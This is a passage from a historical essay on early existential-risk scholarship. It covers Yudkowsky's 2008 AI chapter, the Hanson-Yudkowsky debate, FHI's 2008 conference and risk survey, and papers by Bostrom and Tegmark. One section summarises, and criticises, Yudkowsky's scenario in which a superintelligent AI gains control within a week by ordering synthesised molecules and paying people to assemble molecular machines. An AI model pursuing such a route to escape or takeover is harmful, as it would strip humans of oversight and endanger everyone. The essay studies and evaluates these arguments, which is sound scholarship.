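None of this has to be fatal if people have years to notice a mistake and switch the machine off. The chapter therefore depends heavily on the claim that AI would improve quickly, which is the weakest part of its argument. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own program to make a sudden jump in intelligence, and he explained why by analogy with the first nuclear reactor.

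Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The team added layers slowly, but the pile's behaviour changed abruptly when *k* reached 1. Yudkowsky used *k* for the number of further improvements that one self-improvement makes possible, and he contrasted a value of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006.

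Such a small difference could matter because each improvement leads on average to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on, for a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … If *k* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*), so at 0.9994 the AI makes about 1,667 improvements and stops. At 1.0006 the total grows without limit, and the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,156 rounds.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that AI will behave like uranium. Fermi could calculate beforehand that his pile would reach *k* = 1 between layers 56 and 57, whereas nobody could estimate *k* for a program that rewrites itself. The calculation also treats *k* as constant. One uranium nucleus is as easy to split as another, but a programmer usually makes the easy improvements first, and if later ones get harder, *k* will fall and may drop below 1. Even if *k* stays above 1, the pace depends on how long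 each round takes. In uranium, a round takes a tiny fraction of a second. Yudkowsky pointed out that transistors are very fast too, but an AI might have to run long experiments to find out whether a change helped.

He offered human evolution as further evidence. Our brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, with six times as much prefrontal cortex. Natural selection enlarged them gradually, but people went from caves to skyscrapers very quickly by evolutionary standards. This is better evidence than the reactor because it concerns intelligence, and it suggests that modest changes to a mind can have very large effects. But the change took tens of thousands of years, during which people accumulated tools and knowledge and passed them on to their children, so better brains alone don't explain it.

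Yudkowsky noted that physics allows a brain a million times faster than ours, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. To show how such a mind could get control of anything, he imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, sends designs to laboratories that make biological molecules to order, persuades or pays somebody to mix the products, and uses the result to build molecular machines, all in about a week. He said this was only something he had thought of, and that a faster mind would think of something better. That may be true, but it means that no objection to the details could count against the general claim.

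Hanson, who had commented on the draft, publicly disagreed with Yudkowsky in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), published by the renamed Singularity Institute, collects the exchange. Hanson was a research associate of FHI, and Bostrom had chosen both men for the 2008 volume. Hanson expected progress in AI to come from many firms that buy, sell and copy each other's ideas, as in the rest of the economy, and thought it very unlikely that one project could outgrow all the others together. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind would need much less data and computing than a human one, so a small group could supply enough. He stated this view in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he reluctantly listed his positions "without justifying them" because the two men could not yet agree on what they disagreed about.

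Peter McCluskey, another of the thirteen commenters, tried to defend the conclusion without assuming a fast takeover. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, posted in September 2008, he called the AI chapter probably the most important in the book, but found some of its claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible. He thought the argument needed only an important advantage for whoever got there first, and that this depended only weakly on speed. He was half right, since an AI that takes ten years to become dominant could still do so if its rivals are twenty years behind. But if they are six months behind, they will probably catch up, so what matters is the leader's speed compared with the gap between projects, a gap the chapter does not estimate.

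### The strategies Yudkowsky weighed

Yudkowsky was open about his uncertainty and refused to give narrow confidence intervals. He said he assumed large jumps partly out of caution, as an engineer might design a bridge for a heavier lorry than will ever cross it. But the assumption also determined which plans he thought worth pursuing, and he classified these by how many people must cooperate.

Yudkowsky considered three kinds of plan. Some fail if even one group refuses to take part, such as a worldwide agreement never to build AI, and he thought these were hopeless. Others need a majority, such as a law that makes most researchers publish their safety methods, and they can work if one careless project can do only limited damage. The third kind needs only a local effort with enough talent and money. If the first AI to pass some threshold will decide everything, a majority is no protection,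 because the one project that ignores the rules may be the first. Yudkowsky therefore preferred the local plan, in which one team must build a safe AI before anyone builds an unsafe one, and must succeed at the first attempt. He thought it far easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to bring about global political change. He added that if no sudden jump occurred, people could still switch to a majority strategy later.

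That was also the Singularity Institute's purpose. The coincidence does not make Yudkowsky's reasoning wrong, and he could reply that he had chosen his employer's aims because of that reasoning. An outside reader might still have pressed him on it, particularly since his preference for a small team over laws and agreements depends on the speed claim, for which he had the least evidence.

He doubted that most other ways of reducing the danger would work. Controls on supercomputers would not last, because laptops would eventually be as powerful, and computers, unlike enriched uranium, are everywhere. He thought faster hardware made things worse, since it let people build AI with less understanding and didn't help them make it safe. He also doubted that scientists could first raise human intelligence and leave the problem to cleverer people. Scanning and upgrading a brain, he argued, would take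 more computing power, and probably more knowledge of minds, than building an AI, just as it is easier to build a jumbo jet than to enlarge a living bird to the same size. He held this last opinion without much confidence and said he might change jobs if he turned out to be wrong.

Drawing on personal conversations, Yudkowsky speculated that AI researchers ignored these risks because of their field's history. In his account, they had promised human-level machines since the 1950s and had repeatedly embarrassed themselves, so they now avoided the topic and suspected anyone who worked on safety of claiming to have a design powerful enough to need it. He noted one exception, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose 2003 edition mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and called for more research.

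### The chapter on cognitive biases

Yudkowsky recommended that people read his other chapter, one of the book's background chapters, before the one on AI. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) summarised decades of experiments on how people misjudge probability and harm. In one of them, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were 80, 78 and 88 dollars. People's feelings hardly respond to the number of victims, and Yudkowsky thought the same was true of human deaths. Other studies suggested that people who have lived through small floods treat them as the worst that can happen. Nobody has lived through an extinction, so he expected people to underestimate that too.

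The chapter on cognitive biases gave a reason for the whole book by explaining how sensible people could neglect the largest dangers. Unlike the AI chapter, it rested on published experiments that readers could look up. Yudkowsky called the subject "settled science", which was too strong, since psychologists later failed to reproduce many well-known experiments. However, the main findings about anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary starting number on an estimate) have held up well.

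The chapter also gives readers reason to be suspicious of the one on AI. People find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely to be true. The AI chapter's story of a week-long route from protein folding to molecular machines is very detailed, and Yudkowsky repeated the warning shortly before telling it. He also reported that he once had no worries about AI because he expected such great benefits from it, and that he became worried after working through the problems. He offered this as an example of how people who like a technology overlook its risks.

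The chapter, which was about psychology rather than AI, had admirers well before publication. In May 2007 the entrepreneur Ben Casnocha, a friend of Yudkowsky's, wrote in *Heuristics and Biases* (2007) that it was the best discussion of its subject he had read. Three months later a finance blogger with no such tie recommended it as "a very useful primer" in Naked Capitalism's *On Cognitive Biases and Markets* (2007), and introduced Yudkowsky only as a contributor to another blog. The chapter was then a draft on the Singularity Institute's website. Its first page named the editors of the forthcoming collection, Bostrom and Cirkovic, but not the publisher, Oxford University Press.

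### Reviews and later use

The publisher aimed the book at general readers as well as scholars. The hardback cost £25, and the publisher's description included readers of popular science in the intended audience. The reviewer in *Nature* wrote that the book "works well", and the reviewer in *Natural Hazards Observer* called it "remarkably entertaining" and "risk assessment meets science fiction". The publisher quoted both reviews as praise for the 2011 paperback. None of the quoted praise mentions AI, although the remark about science fiction presumably referred to chapters like Yudkowsky's.

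Seth Baum of Pennsylvania State University wrote the fullest academic review, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. It was very favourable. Baum strongly agreed that nothing was more important than the book's subject, and he saw in the book the beginnings of a separate field of study. He was "particularly glad" that the editors had included "exotic" risks, chiefly AI and nanotechnology, because research on them lacked strong institutional support. He wrote only one sentence on the content of the AI chapter, saying that AI is very hard to assess but might eventually destroy us or, if friendly, protect us from every other catastrophe, and he did not examine the steps that would lead to either outcome.

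Baum also complained that several chapters had missing references and that some were "clearly more authoritative than others". He did not name the chapters, so he may or may not have meant the one on AI. He also found that the book lacked any formal technique for collecting expert opinion, the obvious tool for a risk without data. His review is evidence that a risk specialist thought AI belonged in such a book, but it is not a test of Yudkowsky's argument.

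Some people who had doubted Yudkowsky still did after publication. The science writer John Horgan had interviewed him in 2008, and it went badly. Years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, on Scientific American's blog network, Horgan looked back on the interview and still counted him among the smart people who believe preposterous things.

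The book gave Yudkowsky's argument a form that academics could cite. He had kept the right to distribute the AI chapter, and his website offered it free to anyone who copied it unaltered, so people could already read it without buying the book. But scholars could now cite a chapter with two editors, a university press and page numbers, and the reference would not show that its author had no degree. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, Russell and Norvig cited "Yudkowsky (2008)" in the 2009 edition of their textbook for the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start. Yudkowsky's own note about the 2003 edition shows that they were interested in the subject before the book came out, but they could now send students to a chapter published by Oxford. They went on to describe the challenge as one of keeping evolving AI systems under "checks and balances".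 That idea is hard to find in the chapter, where Yudkowsky wrote that no outside safeguard could be relied on unless the AI itself did not want to do harm.

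## The July 2008 conference, its survey and the policy workshop

Two weeks after the book came out, FHI held a conference with the same title. It ran from 17 to 20 July 2008 at Oxford's Saïd Business School, and the first evening ended with the book's launch. FHI wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008) that it hoped to "increase academic interest in this neglected area". The bioethicist James Hughes, one of the speakers, wrote in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) that Bostrom and Cirkovic had organised the meeting to bring together some of the book's contributors.

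### Twenty-one talks

Sir Crispin Tickell, a former diplomat who ran a programme on policy foresight at the university, gave the keynote. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the American magazine Reason, described the speech there in *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* (FHI paid for his travel but put no conditions on what he wrote). Tickell was worried about overpopulation, worn-out land, shortages of fresh water, climate change, fossil fuels and the loss of species, and only later added dangerous new technologies. He imagined looking back from 2100 on a world of 2.5 billion people with local farming and dispersed communities, which Bailey thought sounded a lot like 1950.

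The programme of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) lists 21 talks, including the keynote but not the organisers' opening and closing remarks. Three consecutive talks on Saturday morning were about dangers from space. In the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), David Morrison reported that astronomers had found more than 80% of the most dangerous near-Earth asteroids. William Napier thought that an impact was unlikely to wipe out humanity any time soon, though it could devastate a continent. He warned that this conclusion rested on only thirty years of observation and might not account for rare, large comets.

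William Potter and Gary Ackerman spoke on nuclear terrorism. Potter cited an estimate that 19 people with about six million dollars could build a crude bomb if they could obtain 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. John Oxford drew lessons from the 1918 influenza pandemic, and Ali Nouri argued that automation in biotechnology would create new opportunities for safeguards as well as new dangers. Dave Frame reviewed the evidence that climate change could threaten human survival, an idea he said was well outside established science.

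Of the 21 talks, only Yudkowsky's "(Artificial) Intelligence: The Wild Card" was about AI, and he began his abstract by admitting that intelligence is difficult to analyse. He had fifty minutes on the Sunday morning, about as long as most speakers, while dangers from space had two and a quarter hours and nuclear weapons had two. He was the only speaker to give two talks, having spoken on the Friday about how to think rationally about the end of the world.

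Bailey's account of the AI talk, in Reason's *The End of Humanity*, mostly matches the chapter in the book. Yudkowsky told the audience that an unfriendly AI would kill everyone, with no final battle and nowhere to hide. He believed that the computers of 2008 were already powerful enough to run an AI, but that researchers did not know how to program one. Bailey called Yudkowsky's main recommendation, more mathematical research on friendly AI, "somewhat self-serving". He recorded no objection from anyone who worked on AI, and the programme included no academic AI researchers.

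Steve Rayner came closest to making one, though he may not have had AI in mind. He directed an Oxford institute that co-sponsored the conference, according to Reason's *TEOTWAWKI!*, and he spoke immediately before Yudkowsky, on why people believe prophecies of doom. He argued that such prophecies typically combine a force greater than humanity with a moral demand that people change their ways, and that modern predictions that claim a scientific basis still follow this pattern. His examples included medieval sects and Melanesian cargo cults. A superintelligence that arrives once and settles everything fits the pattern rather well. This resemblance is a reason to examine why people find the argument convincing, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, since people can believe a true prediction for bad reasons.

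The press gave AI more attention than the university did. CNN's advance story, quoted at length in IEET's *Bostrom and H+ profiled in CNN* (2008), mentioned superintelligent machines near the top, along with Bostrom's warning that a mistake with them could mean human extinction. Bailey put "God-Like Artificial Intelligences" in his headline beside nuclear weapons. He also joked that he might reconsider covering the Singularity Institute's own conferences, so he evidently already knew of the subject. The University of Oxford's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference 2008* (2008) offers seven recordings, none of them of the AI talk, and the Oxford Martin School's summary of the conference lists about a dozen topics, including nanotechnology and insurance, but not AI. There may be a mundane explanation, such as a bad recording, but neither page shows that the conference discussed AI.

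### The survey

During the conference, FHI surveyed the participants (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). For each of eight causes, they gave their best guesses at the chances of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths and human extinction before 2100. The table gives the medians.

| Cause of death, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
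|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
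| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI was the subject of one of the 21 talks, but it tied for first place among the causes of extinction in the survey. Four days after the conference, Sandberg wrote in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008) that the top concerns in the discussions also seemed to include superintelligence, along with biological weapons, nanotechnology weapons and disasters that nobody had yet thought of.

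The result is weak evidence, as Sandberg and Bostrom partly conceded. They called the survey informal and told readers to take it "with a grain of salt". They did not give the number of respondents, although readers could try to count the grey dots that show individual answers in an appendix. The respondents were people who had come to Oxford for four days of talks on catastrophe and chose to fill in the form, so they were probably more worried about extinction than their colleagues. Most of the speakers specialised in fields other than AI, which meant they had no professional reason to exaggerate its danger but also no special knowledge of it.

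Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, and they noted that some people may have left a blank to mean zero. Suppose 30 people returned the form and ten of them skipped the question on AI. The published median would be the middle of the 20 remaining figures. If all ten blanks meant zero, the true median would fall between the fifth and sixth lowest of those 20 figures, and might be far lower than the published one.

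The eight medians for extinction sum to 17.6%, close to the overall figure of 19%, but this does not show that the answers were consistent. The categories overlap, since every nuclear war is also a war, and an army might use an engineered disease or a nanotechnology weapon in one. The list also omitted dangers that respondents added, among them asteroids and a totalitarian world government. Medians also need not add up, even when each person's own figures do. If three people each put the total risk at 10%, but one attributes all of it to AI, one to war and one to disease, the median for each cause is zero and the median total is 10%.

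Two biases that Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned probably also affected the answers. People tend to rate a danger as more probable when it is split into separate causes ("unpacking"), and they judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, as they would have that week. Sandberg wrote more bluntly on his blog that simply asking people for likelihoods invites them to confuse probability with concern.

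For AI, the median probability of a billion deaths was the same as the median for extinction, 5%. A consistent respondent could not rate extinction as the more likely of the two, since it would also kill a billion people, but for every other cause the extinction median was much lower. It was half the billion-death figure for nanotechnology weapons, a fifth for engineered pandemics and a hundredth for natural pandemics. The most obvious interpretation is that the typical respondent expected an AI disaster on that scale to leave no survivors. Yudkowsky had argued this, so the respondents may have been following him, or may have thought it through and agreed. They may also have had so little idea that they wrote 5% twice. The answers were round numbers from an unknown number of people, so they aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

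The 5% also combines two guesses, because the form had no question about how likely superintelligent AI was to exist by 2100. Someone who gave it a 10% chance of existing and, if it did, a 50% chance of killing everyone would answer 5%. So would someone who gave it a 50% chance of existing and, if it did, a 10% chance of killing everyone. They would disagree about how likely the technology was and how dangerous it would be, and both questions matter for policy.

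Another reason for caution is that AI shared the top of the table with molecular nanotechnology, which would build products atom by atom. Nanotechnology was the subject of the talk after Yudkowsky's, and the speakers expected it within a couple of decades. Nobody has yet built the desktop factories they described. The respondents may have been right about one speculative technology and wrong about the other, but the same method produced both figures.

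### How the figures travelled

Oxford's archive lists the review status of *Global catastrophic risks survey* as "Reviewed (other)", with no details of who reviewed it or how. The survey was a five-page technical report with a disclaimer on its cover that the views in it are not necessarily FHI's, although one of its two authors ran FHI. It has nonetheless long been cited, mainly because there was so little else to cite. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) wrote in *Risk Analysis* that no existing estimate of the risk of human extinction rested on a rigorous method.

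Some later writers used the figures cautiously. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the survey's medians for one of three rough approaches to estimating the probability that a pandemic would end humanity. They warned that the estimates were probably "highly subjective and unreliable", and that nobody had checked how well the respondents' stated probabilities matched actual outcomes. In October 2021, Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* still reproduced the survey's column for extinction, along with the caveat that the figures should be taken with a grain of salt.

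Other sources used the survey's figures without the caveats. The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* describes telling people, partly on the basis of the survey, that the risk of extinction this century was about 10%, or between 5 and 19%. It also quotes a July 2018 Vox article that cited the survey and gave the same range, and asks where the 5% came from. The figure may have been the median for AI or for nanotechnology weapons, in which case the risk from a single cause was being used as the lower limit for the total risk.

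A 2025 peer-reviewed article by ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, describes the survey's respondents as "global catastrophic risk experts". Some certainly were, but Sandberg and Bostrom had called them only participants. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who used to run FHI's administration, noted that the figures were subjective and that the 19% is similar to the one in six that Toby Ord gave for existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020). That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Ord worked with FHI for years and co-wrote one of the conference talks, "Probing the Improbable", so he may have answered the survey himself.

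Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 published claims of this kind in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020). They complained that researchers in the field often cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist. Among other methods, they recommended the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

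A much larger survey now exists for AI, though it did not use that technique. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that in 2024 Grace and colleagues published answers from 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The median was therefore below 10% under one wording and at least 10% under another. That is roughly in line with the 5% of 2008, or somewhat higher, though the newer question covered more outcomes. The newer survey is better evidence because readers know how many people answered and what their field was, and can see how much the wording mattered. It still has weaknesses, since people could decline to answer, and knowing how to build AI systems does not make anyone an expert on extinction. But it shows, as the Oxford survey could not, that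 by then the worry was common among people who work on AI.

### The policy workshop

On 21 July, the day after the conference closed, 28 people met at the James Martin 21st Century School to work out what the British government should do about such risks. Tickell chaired the meeting, and James Martin attended. Two participants were civil servants. Dan Hamza-Goodacre worked on adapting to climate change at Defra, the department for the environment, food and rural affairs, and John Tesh was a deputy director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the part of the Cabinet Office that prepares for emergencies. The list of participants also includes Yudkowsky, as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute.

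The group made six recommendations, which Tickell printed at the front of the minutes. In brief, the government should:

- pay for more research on the most severe catastrophes that could happen in the next 10 to 50 years
- do more internationally to stop the spread of nuclear material, especially highly enriched uranium
- plan for several catastrophes at once, and for a breakdown of public order
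- use two planned bills to create a more stable market for investment in adaptation
- assess catastrophic risks with the best available forecasting methods, and watch for bias
- promote an international process to assess the risks of new biotechnologies and find ways to regulate them

None of them names AI. The first would cover an AI disaster if one seemed possible within fifty years, but an official reading it would be unlikely to realize that. The fifth mentions the Delphi technique, peer review and the danger of cognitive biases, so the group was asking the government to take much more care than FHI had taken with its own survey that week.

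The workshop had no session on AI. The speakers covered social collapse, nuclear terrorism, climate change and emergency planning. Bostrom opened the discussion, and AI appears in the minutes of his talk only in a list of the book's subjects. He gave practical advice on biotechnology and uranium, and suggested larger stocks of food. Yudkowsky may have raised AI in the discussions, but the minutes do not record it and do not identify who spoke.

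The officials' own methods would have made it hard for anyone to list a danger with no past cases and no date. Tesh described the National Risk Register, a list of the main dangers to the country that the government was about to publish. His staff had asked about a hundred people around the government which risks to include, and the list looked five years ahead. One participant objected that some of the greatest risks might not arrive for fifteen years or more but needed preparation now. Tesh replied that his office was free to look further ahead, and that five years was enough for most common risks.

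The people who worried about AI also had little to ask a government for. Potter could tell the officials to replace highly enriched uranium with a safer grade in civilian reactors, and Hamza-Goodacre could list four ways to respond to an overheated classroom. But Yudkowsky had said the day before that neither money nor regulation offered an easy solution to AI, and in his chapter he had put his hopes in a small, talented team. The survey's respondents did not agree on what to recommend to policymakers about AI and other new technologies. Some wanted governments to stop funding them, and others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the right people developed them first.

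## Journal articles on extinction and low-probability risks

Bostrom and his colleagues found it easier to interest academic journals than governments, though mostly with papers on subjects other than AI. In these papers, they argued that human extinction would be so bad that it deserves study even if it is unlikely, and they proposed ways to reason about disasters that have never happened. Their argument applies equally to AI and to other risks, such as comets.

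Bostrom wrote the first of the papers at Yale and published two more from Oxford in 2003, two years before FHI opened.

### A journal for speculative work

"Existential Risks" came out in March 2002 in the Journal of Evolution and Technology. The journal, since renamed the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes itself in its *Journal History* as a scholarly home for subjects that many mainstream journals "shun as too speculative, radical, or interdisciplinary". Bostrom was its first editor and Hanson its second. Its 2003 contents page, on the website of IEET, the institute that took it over in 2004, lists a design for a tiny factory built with nanotechnology, an essay on cyborg athletes and an article by Cirkovic on why the search for alien intelligence matters to transhumanists. The journal has accepted about a fifth of the papers it receives, but that rate doesn't show what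 standard the rejected papers failed to meet.

Bostrom thanked "several anonymous referees" for their comments. The people he thanked by name included Hanson, nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, and Singularity Institute co-founder Brian Atkins. He had also discussed the paper with Keith DeRose and Peter Singer, two well-known philosophers outside this circle.

The paper's lasting contribution was a vocabulary. Besides defining existential risk, Bostrom divided it into four classes:

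- bangs, in which a sudden disaster wipes out humanity
- crunches, in which people survive but never develop into something more advanced
- shrieks, in which they do, but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable
- whimpers, in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses everything worth having

A badly programmed superintelligence can cause a bang, if it kills everyone, or a shriek, if it only imposes the wrong goals. Bostrom gave the first possibility one short paragraph and referred readers who wanted more analysis to an early version of Yudkowsky's in-house report. The journal's referees may have read that report too, but they could approve the paper without checking the works it cited.

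Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He wrote that one could reach such a figure by estimating each danger separately and combining the results, or by looking for indirect evidence, such as the absence of visible alien civilisations, which might mean that most civilisations destroy themselves. But he carried out neither calculation, and he called the 25% his subjective opinion. A referee could have asked whether the classes overlap or whether the indirect evidence had another explanation, but could not have checked the number. Bostrom added that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability were 1%, because of what was at stake. That claim depends on an argument about value rather than technology, which he published the following year.

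Before that, in 2003, Bostrom published "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" in The Philosophical Quarterly, a general philosophy journal whose referees had no reason to favour transhumanist ideas. The paper argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of the survivors choose to run them, or we are almost certainly living in one. The argument assumes that a computer can host a conscious mind, as many philosophers of mind already believed. The rest is mostly counting. If simulated people vastly outnumber the others and you can't tell which kind you are, you should conclude that you are probably simulated. Referees could check this reasoning without believing any forecast. Its publication shows that an ordinary philosophy journal would print a very strange conclusion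 if readers could follow every step of the argument.

### How much a delay would cost

Bostrom (2003) published *Astronomical Waste* in *Utilitas*, a journal for the study of utilitarianism, which holds that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. He asked what this view implies if people could one day settle other star systems. He thanked the established moral philosophers John Broome, Roger Crisp and James Lenman, as well as Hanson and Cirkovic.

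He began with the observation that stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. To estimate the loss, he took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars. On one published estimate, a computer powered by a single star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. The whole supercluster could therefore run

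10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a computer can host a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with biological humans. If ten billion people could live around each star, the total would be 10²³ people, and every second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. He said the exact numbers did not matter as long as they were huge.

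Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, because extinction would lose all of the future, whereas delay loses only a little of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts one billion years and its value is spread evenly, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of that value. Cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% on average. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years in exchange for that reduction, and longer if the future is longer. Any delay that people could really cause would last years or decades, so a one-point reduction in risk would far outweigh it.

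The size of the future population doesn't affect this comparison, because delay and extinction both waste the same kind of future and the number of people in it cancels out. A reader who rejects Bostrom's figures for planet-sized computers can therefore still accept that safety matters more than speed. Bostrom needed the figure of 10²⁹ to show that preventing extinction would do more good than other causes, such as relieving poverty.

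The conclusion depends on several premises about value. Future lives must be worth living, which Bostrom thought likely for a civilisation that could cross space. Their value, or at least some important part of it, must add up, so that a happy person counts for as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one. And a benefit must not count for much less because it comes later. Bostrom said that his conclusion could survive "some degree" of discounting, but the degree has to be tiny. If people value a benefit 1% less for each year they have to wait, a year's delay loses 1% of the value of the whole future, and a percentage point of safety is worth a delay of roughly one year instead of ten million. Economists often use higher rates. Utilitarians commonly reject such rates for moral questions, arguing that a person's pain is no less bad for happening later, so readers of Utilitas were most likely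 to grant the premise.

Many philosophers would object to an earlier step, the idea that people who never exist lose anything. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction would harm the people who die in it but not the trillions who would then never be born. Bostrom calculated that, on this view, sudden extinction would deprive each of six billion people of about 40 years of life. That is a terrible loss, but it is in the same range as the harm from poverty and disease, and someone who holds this view might do more good by working on those.

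Bostrom replied that some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from space colonization, because researchers could find a way to stop ageing or superhuman AI could arrive within their lifetimes. Since technology forecasts often fail, he thought nobody could justify putting the chance below about 1%. If those people went on to live for billions of years with greatly improved minds, even a 1% chance of that future could be enormously valuable to each of them, and extinction would eliminate it.

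This reply is weaker than the main argument, because a billion years of life may not be worth nearly ten million times as much as a hundred. Bostrom conceded that extra wealth, at least, soon stops making people much happier. The reply also has the awkward consequence of giving up the priority of safety over speed. People who need new medicine to live long enough to reach the stars will be dead if it comes too late, so someone who cares only about them has to weigh the risk of extinction against the certainty of death from old age. Bostrom accepted this and limited his claim that safety always comes first to utilitarians who count possible people.

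Philosophers could check nearly every step of Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", because most of the steps are arithmetic or conditional claims of the form "if you value this, you should do that". The paper does not list the things that might kill everyone, and it mentions superhuman AI only as a possible route to a longer life. It gave people who worried about AI a reason to care about small probabilities, but it did not estimate any. Later writers adopted the title more readily than the argument. According to the entry on the term on the EA Forum, a website for people who want to do the most good they can, these writers usually mean the value lost through extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost through delayed technological development.

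### What survivors can learn from the Earth's age

In December 2005, a few weeks after FHI's first budget year began, Nature published a one-page paper by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark about whether the universe might destroy us without warning. American science grants and fellowships funded the work, which began at a workshop organised with the John Templeton Foundation. FHI provided an affiliation and Bostrom's time.

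The subject came from some people's fear that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might destroy the Earth. The collider could create a black hole, create a lump of "strange matter" that converts everything it touches into more of itself, or tip empty space into a lower energy state, which is called vacuum decay. Vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Physicists had answered that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions all the time and have not destroyed the Earth.

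Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, the longer version of the Nature paper, explained why this answer is too quick. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Even if such disasters destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any people still alive would find that their own planet had survived, without knowing how extraordinarily lucky they were. So the Earth's survival can't by itself show that the disasters are rare.

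Tegmark and Bostrom looked for a fact that survival does not guarantee, and chose the date the Earth formed. If vacuum decay strikes at random, once every τ years on average in any given place, the chance that a region of space is still intact *t* years after the Big Bang is e^(−*t*/τ). With τ at one billion years, for instance, a region is about 55 times as likely to last five billion years as nine billion. A planet can form only where space is still intact, so if decay is frequent, most planets with living observers will have formed early.

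Astronomers had estimated how many habitable planets formed at each time. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied that estimate by the chance of survival to get the formation dates that observers should expect to find for their own planets. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that delay reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same factor. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such catastrophes struck a given place more than once every 1.1 billion years on average, fewer than one observer in a thousand would find that their planet formed so late. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that the catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years.

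The Brookhaven physicists had estimated that nature causes the dangerous kind of collision at least a thousand times as often as their collider would, which puts the risk from the collider at less than one in a trillion per year.

Eight days after the paper was published, the physicist Adrian Kent (2005) wrote in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that it contained "a fundamental error". He denied that frequent planet-destroying disasters would mean that most civilisations arose earlier than ours. He was right about many disasters. If a black hole swallows only one planet, that planet's chance of having survived depends on how long it has existed, not on when it formed, so its formation date cannot be used to infer how often such disasters happen. The original argument works for vacuum decay because that destroys the space in which later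 planets would have formed.

Kent withdrew his comment two days later. The longer version has the same date and thanks him and two others for "spotting loopholes". In it, Tegmark and Bostrom used the formation date only for vacuum decay. For the other disasters, they pointed out that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or strange matter, as far as anyone can tell from their gravitational pull on one another, and that astronomers can see very old stars that have not collapsed. The supplement to the Nature paper had already made part of this distinction, but the printed page had not. A referee is well placed to check this kind of step, but it was printed uncorrected. The revision did not change the final bound.

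The science writer Philip Ball (2005), in *Are you confident about that?*, was skeptical of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper on Nature's own news service. He compared it with an earlier attempt to predict how long humanity will last using only the assumption that we live at a typical time, and wondered whether Tegmark and Bostrom had also conjured knowledge out of ignorance. The comparison is a little unfair, because they used data on when planets form. But they also assumed that we are typical observers, which astronomical observations cannot test. Ball also mistook their upper limit on how often planets are destroyed for an estimate.

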